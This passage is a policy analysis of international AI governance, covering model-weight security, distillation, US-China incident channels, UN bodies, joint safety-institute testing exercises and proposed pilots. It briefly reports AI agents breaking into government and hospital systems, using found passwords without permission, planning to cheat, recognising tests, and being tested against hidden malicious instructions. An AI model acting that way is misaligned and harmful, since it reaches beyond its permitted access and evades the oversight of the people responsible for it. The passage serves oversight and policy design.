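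ICAO also typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted standard. That pace is tolerable in aviation because an aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but a leading AI company may release a new model every few weeks. Binding international rules for AI would therefore have to cover things that change slowly, such as who must test a model and how much access the testers get, and leave the tests themselves to a technical body that can revise them at any time. AI regulators also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas aviation regulators can ground an aircraft after a crash.

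### Waiting for an international solution

Governments can use an expected international agreement as a reason to postpone their own laws. From 2012, EU law required airlines to pay for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. Before the first payments fell due, the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents so that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could agree on a global scheme. ICAO adopted a weaker one in 2016, and a decade after the suspension most of those flights were still exempt. The United States and China had also pressed the EU to back down, so it might have done so anyway, but the promise of a global scheme made the retreat look like a temporary delay.

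In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. A law that depends on a joint centre's tests could likewise be delayed whenever the centre falls behind.

This danger is smaller in Washington at present, because President Trump opposes federal legislation for other reasons, including competition with China. It could grow if Congress came close to passing a bill and companies argued that Congress should wait for common tests. Legislators can guard against this by setting a date in the law after which the national regulator uses its own test if there is no joint test. Some companies would then have to prepare for two tests in succession, but a firm deadline justifies the extra work.

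### What could leak from shared research

A safety centre would handle information that is dangerous in different ways. For example, researchers testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon have to record its correct answers, and publishing those answers would do some of the harm the test is meant to prevent. The centre could publish its method and overall result while keeping the correct answers in a secure archive, but outside scientists would then find it harder to check the work.

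Company secrets are even harder to contain, because researchers carry them in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could steal the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of this knowledge. A visiting scientist might learn how a lab trains its models without copying any files, and members with their own AI companies would have an obvious use for what the scientist learned.

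Even a model's answers can be valuable. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In September, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported an official warning that companies based in China were doing this to American models. Anthropic counts an extraction as successful if it yields at least about 10,000 transcripts and they noticeably improve another model at high-risk tasks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary of the company's report. Kestrel's two rounds of testing in the Arden example would have produced 6,000 transcripts. A centre that kept the records of several such evaluations would therefore hold a collection worth stealing, even if it had never held a model.

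Companies now defend against distillation by showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. Safety testers often need the original, since it can reveal that a model was planning to cheat. Developers and the centre will have to agree on who may read it, where, and how soon the centre must delete it.

### The five security levels

The worst leak would be of a model's weights, because a thief could then remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. Belfield judges protection against this on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes the strongest attack that a company's defences would probably stop.

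| Level | Attack it would probably stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
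| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below it, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

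Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. In February it described measures against most non-state attackers, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Weights can fill several terabytes, and copying out two terabytes at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days. But the company said these measures are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or targeted attacks by states, and it added in an August report that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic recommends roughly level four for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams.

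As of December 2025, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because someone can copy a company's weights without the company noticing, and a state that had a copy would keep quiet.

### How new members change the risk

The risk of a model being stolen depends more on how many sites hold it than on how many countries are involved. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing the model from any one site, and the chances are independent. With *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2% for one site, 13% for seven and 22% for twelve. The 2% is invented, and real attackers would look for the weakest site, so the true increase could be larger. Twelve countries that shared a single site would avoid nearly all of the increase.

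*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few physical locations for a different reason, to let inspectors monitor how people use a model. It warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. Hardware that physically controls access to the weights may eventually help with both security and monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that such hardware could let countries verify each other's promises about where a model runs and who uses it.

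Adding countries also gives more people access. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the first atomic bombs, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. But Theodore Hall, who also passed secrets from the laboratory to the Soviet Union, was American, so excluding allies wouldn't have kept the project secure. Working with outside partners can also expose a model by accident. In 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to several models, though not to the weights. They could access one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, and Anthropic found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

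Anthropic's policy says that developers and states bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This is true only if the worry is that a member would use a stolen model recklessly. A member that obeyed every safety rule might still copy a model to help its own companies or armed forces.

The choice of members probably matters less for model theft at today's level of security than it will later. A state that can already defeat level-three defences doesn't need to join the project to steal a model. For now, the added risk comes mainly from members whose networks are weak enough to let in criminals or less capable states. Once the labs reach level four or five, a disloyal member would be one of the few remaining ways to steal a model, and governments would have to choose partners much more carefully.

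Belfield proposes keeping the allied partnership's computers under American guard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that such strict security would probably make it harder to recruit and keep staff and would slow research. A testing institute can avoid much of these problems because its researchers can work on a developer's premises without holding the model's weights.

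### Design rules and who pays for them

| Rule | Problem it reduces | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put the regulator and the project in separate agencies, with separate ministers and budgets | Favouritism towards a public lab | Taxpayers, who pay for some expertise twice |
| Apply the same tests and penalties to public and private labs | Unfair competition | The public lab, which loses time |
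| Give project benefits only to countries that enforce the common minimum | Undercutting | Governments that hoped to attract companies with looser rules |
| Set legal deadlines that don't depend on the project | Delay | Companies, which may face two tests in succession |
| Let regulators repeat any test and stop recognising another country's results | Shared mistakes | Regulators and companies, through repeated work |
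| Lend experts to the project for fixed terms | Loss of staff from regulators | The project, which has to keep training newcomers |
| Bring researchers to the model and keep weights at very few sites | Theft | Members without a site, and researchers who have to travel |

Separating the agencies is the most urgent of these for any government that already funds a lab, because the AEC and the FAA show how long a combined agency can last. The regulator also needs a few researchers of its own. Without them, it would have to accept the project's advice on whether the project's lab was safe.

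Security is likely to be the most expensive item, and companies won't willingly pay for all of it. They benefit from protecting their weights, which are valuable property, but gain little from building a secure room for a foreign evaluation team. Mehta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who thinks the labs should "be required to do a lot more" to protect themselves. It would be sensible for the law to make companies pay for protecting their models, and for the project's members to pay for the extra precautions their visits require.

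## Would the United States and China take part?

Most frontier developers are American, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. A project or agency that included every country except these two would have little authority over the companies that matter most.

Some plans need the United States and China more than others. National oversight mainly needs Washington to act on the American companies, and a safety research centre could publish useful methods without either country. But Scholefield and colleagues think their conditional treaty would be effective only if both joined, and sharing the benefits of advanced AI eases a race only if the racing countries take part. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised the same doubt about the Call for Control, which neither country had signed.

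### What President Trump has said

Trump's tone on the dangers of AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026, but he opposed international control throughout. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

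On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations report his next remark differently. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), using a report from the news agency AFP, and Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, both say he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Opposing "robust" regulation would include opposing strict American laws, while opposing "globalist" regulation would cover only international ones. The difference may not matter much, because in AFP's version Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" AI, which could cover both.

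Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That leaves room for some cooperation. American and British testers jointly assessed a Chinese model in July, and Washington has since proposed an alert system to Beijing. In a 2025 speech to the UN, Trump offered to lead an international effort to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. The administration seems to object mainly to foreigners having authority over American companies, so it would be more open to a testing institute than to an agency that can order a company to stop.

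### What the new Congress could change

Once Democrats control both houses in January, they could fund joint testing through CAISI, call officials to explain their talks with China, and require regular reports on those talks. They could also attach conditions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

Only the president can negotiate with other countries, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Once negotiated, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats would need many Republican votes for either. Congress can also approve some international agreements by ordinary majorities, but the president would still have to negotiate them.

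Congress could also make cooperation harder. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in American spending laws, has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special clearance. A similar clause for AI would keep CAISI from testing models with a Chinese institute. Members of both parties worry about China obtaining American technology, so even a Congress that took AI safety seriously might support a project with allies but forbid one with China.

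### What China asks for

China already supervises its AI developers closely. But its main rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company develops and uses internally. Chinese regulators may have other ways to reach those models, but the written rules leave a gap similar to the one in an American release gate.

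China calls for more international governance of AI than the United States does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The initiative also opposes attempts to disrupt the supply chain and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Belfield's allied partnership, backed by limits on chip exports, is almost exactly the kind of arrangement it opposes.

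In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. That would make it more of a development agency than an inspection body, although it could also set safety standards.

China has also taken part in most of the international meetings. Both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023. China signed the closing statement of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But at a summit in Spain in February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign a non-binding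 declaration on AI in warfare.

China has so far given up little by supporting a global institution. It is well behind in computing power, so it would gain from shared access to technology and from any rule that slowed the leader. Its initiative also stresses national sovereignty, which a government can easily invoke to keep inspectors out. Beijing would give better evidence of commitment by permitting a Chinese developer to let foreign testers examine a model before release. American developers have already given the UK's AI Security Institute this kind of access.

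### Direct talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the few red lines both governments have accepted, though they set up no way to verify compliance.

The talks resumed in a different setting in 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described an AI discussion during that month's trade talks as the first under the two countries'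 trade mechanism.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject "super intelligence". Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

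An alert channel could be useful because a runaway AI agent may look like an attack by a state. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. An early message naming the company and the servers involved could prevent retaliation and would help the hospital shut the agents out.

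The two governments still have to settle how the channel would work. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the details they need to agree on: what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report and how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it still wasn't public in mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

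A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The governments could test the AI channel with regular exercises, so that they would at least notice an unanswered message before a crisis.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On the 11th, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that work on it had begun (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). On the 24th, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as set for that month, and it isn't clear whether the officials met on time. Abiri wants the two sides to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a more ambitious subject than incident alerts because it could lead each government to change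 its own rules.

Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen, where they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the claim fits poorly with Trump's speech in the same city that day, so it needs confirmation from either government.

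Putting AI into the trade talks gets the subject more attention than a separate group of experts might, because Bessent meets senior Chinese officials regularly. But the trade truce expires in January 2027, and if the talks break down, the AI dialogue could stop with them. California might offer another route. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try out cooperation before the federal government does. States can't make treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with China, and it already receives incident reports under SB 53.

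### Chips, smuggling and copied models

Disputes over technology make cooperation harder. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in a foreign data centre, and Washington wants to prevent that. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

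Export controls help the United States keep its lead, which gives Beijing a reason to see American safety proposals as another way to hold China back. Washington might also bargain with the controls, for example by relaxing some of them in exchange for inspections, but it would then be supplying a rival with computing power in return for promises that are hard to check.

Smuggling creates a problem for the narrow agency that would only count chips and look for very large training runs. If Chinese data centres contain smuggled American chips, an accurate count would reveal them, so the data centres' owners would have good reason to keep inspectors out even if they were training nothing dangerous. Negotiators might have to promise not to punish anyone for chips already in place, which the American officials who enforce export controls would dislike.

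Distillation makes joint testing harder, because an American lab may refuse to give Chinese researchers test records that could help them copy its model. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

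Each dispute therefore blocks a different kind of joint work. An alert channel avoids nearly all of these disputes, because a government can describe an incident without revealing how many chips it has or handing over a model's outputs. This is probably why the two governments agreed on a channel first.

### What the United Nations can do

A UN resolution in August 2025 created two permanent bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the evidence. The panel can't prescribe policies or study military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others that alternates between Geneva and New York, starting in Geneva in July 2026. It can't make binding rules.

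The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against them. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour. The vote shows that the UN can start a scientific body over American objections, but it doesn't give that body access to American models.

Interest in AI has grown quickly at the United Nations. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. In the same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Council members had disagreed a year earlier over whether governance should be centralised or left to national frameworks.

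The United States and China still disagreed when the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) summarises the speeches. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls, and China's called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council could impose binding rules only if all three accepted them.

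The invited speakers were closer to each other. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that three of them made proposals for reporting AI incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and Dario Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of those that affect global security. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI.

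Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments have already banned the weapons themselves, so this would require little more of them. Checking compliance would be much harder than agreeing to the ban. Amodei also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's promises.

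Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share the full records of what their agents did. Those records would have helped other organisations understand the July attack on Hugging Face. But American developers would probably resist publishing them, for fear that competitors would use them to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. A regulator could collect the full records and publish only the parts that defenders need.

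A channel between two countries isn't enough. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. Nothing in the announced American-Chinese arrangement would require anyone to warn Australia. A wider system could use the same definitions and forms and include any country that agreed to report its own incidents.

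### Allies, middle powers or everyone

Governments could build a project around the United States and its allies, around middle powers without either giant, or around all the major powers.

| | The US and its allies | Middle powers only | All major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could achieve | Joint tests of unreleased American models; strong security | Open safety research; shared tests; a trusted go-between | Incident alerts; a few bans; rules that bind both rivals |
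| What it would miss | Chinese developers and their open models | Direct authority over the leading labs | Probably speed, and work on secret models |
| Markets | Very strong | Strong in the EU | Covers nearly all customers |
| Chip supply | Controls most of it | Controls key parts, but needs American technology | Controls all of it, but rivals would have to agree |
| Expertise | The most, including the leading companies | Strong universities and testing institutes | The widest, but hard to share |

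*The US and its allies* would have the most resources. American companies design the leading AI chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The members could also test American models before release, as Britain already does. But they could pause dangerous work only while they stayed ahead, and leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind in the UK institute's cyber tests. If Chinese developers kept up that pace, the allies could pause for about three months without losing their lead, but not for a year. The allies could pause longer if copying explains most of China's progress, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to copy.

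An allied project also depends on the US government. A president could withdraw American models or security clearances at any time, and the other members would lose most of what they had joined for.

Middle powers could start without waiting for the United States or China. Their greatest strength is the European market, where the EU can enforce its AI Act. They also include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. But ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California, so the US government could answer any Dutch threat with one of its own. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Middle powers are therefore much more likely to persuade the American labs to accept tests than to force them to stop.

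The independence of countries such as Canada and Singapore could be useful in a research centre. Chinese and American scientists might both accept a test designed by a Canadian or Singaporean team, and neither government would have to let the other into its own laboratory. The centre could begin with open models from both countries. It would still need the EU's legal powers or a company's consent to study newer models.

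The United States, China, Russia, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea are already working together on a large scientific project, the ITER fusion reactor in France. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to begin operating the reactor in 2016, but now expect research to start in 2034. Fusion was also an easier subject than AI, because no member expected to gain a decisive advantage over the others within a few years. In December 2024, the United States and China narrowed their general agreement on scientific cooperation to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which makes a joint AI laboratory unlikely soon.

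A body that includes every major power would do better to begin with incident reporting and a few bans, since each side gains from these even if it distrusts the other. Testing unreleased models suits a group of allies, which already has some of the necessary access. Middle powers can run open research. Governments can belong to more than one of these bodies. Britain, for example, could test American models with CAISI, contribute researchers to an open research centre, and report incidents through the UN.

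## Near-term steps that would test both approaches

Governments can test how well national regulators and an international project work together before committing to a large project. Small trials would be enough to start with, and government testing institutes have already run a few.

### What the testing institutes have tried

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, includes the institutes of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation.

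The network has published three joint exercises. In each, the members mainly wanted to learn how to test a model together, not whether a particular model was dangerous.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for leaks and fraud and two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Subject | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents: leaks of private information, fraud and hacking |
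| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea (leaks and fraud); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that in the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems and got scores more than 5 percentage points apart. The testers shared their code and traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of the model's reply and how long a reply it allowed. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score of 96.4%.

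On a reading test, the American team measured the model's score at 82.7 out of 100 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the British had used basic ones. Both results were valid, so no correction could remove the difference. A regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have reached opposite decisions depending on which institute it asked.

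The second exercise tested whether safeguards work outside English. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgements. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway. The main results come from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

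The third exercise, on agents, was the largest. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, explain that the agents worked with simulated tools, which made the tests less realistic but prevented accidents. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to fetch someone else's chat history or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports results for about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations and different models, the highest rates were about 99%.

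The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were too lenient. Regulators therefore still need people to mark the results, which makes large tests of agents expensive. In the hacking tests, agents ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

The work was less evenly shared than the lists of participants suggest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the leaders of every exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the published records don't show it running a model in any of them. Canada was in much the same position, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. The AI judges were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili,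 and the people best able to notice this had the least control over the judging.

American involvement declined too. The United States helped lead the first exercise, isn't listed as a participant in the report on the second, and took no part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. But in July 2026 the network finished its first guidance for evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Members plan to agree next on best practice for testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

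Britain and the United States have gone further together. In 2024, their institutes separately tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, on subjects including biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings jointly. These tests are good evidence that two governments can jointly examine an unreleased model if its developer agrees. But neither institute could block a release, so no regulator had to decide whether to rely on the other country's result.

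### The Paris Declaration

In the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also known as the Paris Call, governments and companies promised to do more of this work together. The text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

1. *Common evaluation.* The signatories will develop a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and put them in a public repository.
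2. *Responsibility.* Everyone involved in AI will answer for their own part in it and follow the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers will disclose known risks and make sure they can shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
3. *Warnings.* The signatories will share information about serious incidents. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to report their concerns.

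The Dutch government lists nine governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. On 10 November Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is official and probably more reliable.

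The United States didn't sign the document, although Bessent took part in the meeting that produced it. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. Only four of the testing network's ten members signed, and the EU as a whole did not.

The declaration is not legally binding and sets no deadlines. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing anything. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

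The declaration is still a useful basis for trials because it combines shared testing methods with standards that national authorities enforce. The G20 in 2027 may also serve as an informal deadline. Britain wants to take international AI norms there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and would have a stronger case if it could present results. Each of the five pilots below could produce results by the end of that year. Their sizes and pass marks are illustrative.

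### A test that several regulators accept

The European Commission and South Korea could agree to accept the same test result for one model. Both have laws that require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The UK's institute, which cannot impose such requirements, could run the test, and a second institute could repeat it.

The test should address a narrow question, such as how often an agent uses a password it has found but has no permission to use. Before testing starts, the institutes would write down the exact model version, the instructions, the limit on reply length and the scoring method. The 2024 exercise shows why these details matter.

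They would also need enough trials to tell a mistake from chance. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time and two institutes run 500 trials each. Chance alone could put their results 6 percentage points apart. With 3,000 trials each, a gap of more than about 2.5 points would suggest that the institutes had done something differently.

The regulators would have to agree on the measurement, but each could set its own limit. If the model misbehaved once in 800 trials, a country that tolerated one failure in 500 could approve it, while a country that tolerated one in 1,000 could demand changes. This makes agreement much easier, because each government still decides how much risk to accept.

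The pilot needs a developer willing to provide a model, two testing teams, and lawyers to confirm that each regulator may rely on foreign evidence. Any of the developers that signed in Paris could volunteer. Regulators would learn whether they can trust tests they didn't run, and the institutes would learn whether their methods can withstand a legal challenge from a company that fails the tests.

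The pilot would succeed if both regulators used the result in a real decision and the company didn't have to take an equivalent test twice. It would fail if either regulator privately repeated the whole test before deciding, or if the institutes still couldn't explain why their results differed after comparing code.

The US government would be hard to include because its August framework for testing models is secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't even disclose the measurements. CAISI could still help run the test without promising to accept the result.

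### A common channel for incident reports

An AI company that causes a serious incident may have to report it several times. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach. None of these rules ensures that a third country whose computers were affected is told.

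The governments that signed in Paris could agree with the EU and California on one reporting form. A company would send it to its own regulator, which would pass a summary to every affected government within 24 hours. The summary would cover what happened, which systems the model reached and whether it still had access. Each government would need a duty officer, a secure connection and legal permission to share confidential reports.

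Each participating government could begin by separately classifying the same 20 past incidents, including the break-ins of summer 2026, as serious or not. Much of their agreement could be due to chance. If two governments each label 80% of incidents serious at random, they will agree on 68% of them on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 15 of the 20 incidents, or 75%, would therefore be only slightly better than chance and a sign that the definitions needed work.

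Unannounced drills would come next, and then real reports. National regulators would get early warning of failures that might soon happen at home. The international project would learn whether governments pass on embarrassing news about their own companies, which is a fairly good test of whether they would cooperate on anything harder.

An incident-reporting channel would succeed if an affected government learned of at least one serious incident through it before the public did, and fail if governments kept learning of incidents from journalists. A year with no reports would be ambiguous, because companies might have had no incidents or might have kept quiet. The auditors that six American developers have promised to hire by 31 December could help tell which by comparing a sample of internal records with the reports sent through the channel.

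The threat of lawsuits may discourage reporting. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. Governments could promise not to use the report itself as evidence in court, while still letting victims prove the same facts in other ways.

### Joint research on questions that regulators choose

AISI's Alignment Project already funds research with foreign partners. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 per project.

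The partners went from launch to grants in about seven months without a treaty or a new building, which is encouraging evidence about speed. The programme is weaker evidence for a joint project, because one country runs it and companies supply part of the resources. It also doesn't test whether regulators will use the research, because no regulator has to respond to it.

A joint round of grants could fill that gap. At least four governments would fund it, and the regulator in each would submit one question it needed answered within a year. The EU, for example, might ask how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested. Reviewers from all the funding countries would choose the projects, and a second team would try to reproduce any result a regulator planned to use.

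According to the UK institute's account of the network's Seoul meeting, France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Regulators could answer those questions in writing before researchers receive any money. That would make it hard for regulators to claim later that a result they disliked was irrelevant.

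£20 million would pay for about 40 projects of the Alignment Project's average size. Regulators would learn which of their questions researchers can answer quickly. Researchers would learn what evidence regulators need, which is often more practical than the evidence needed to publish in a scientific journal.

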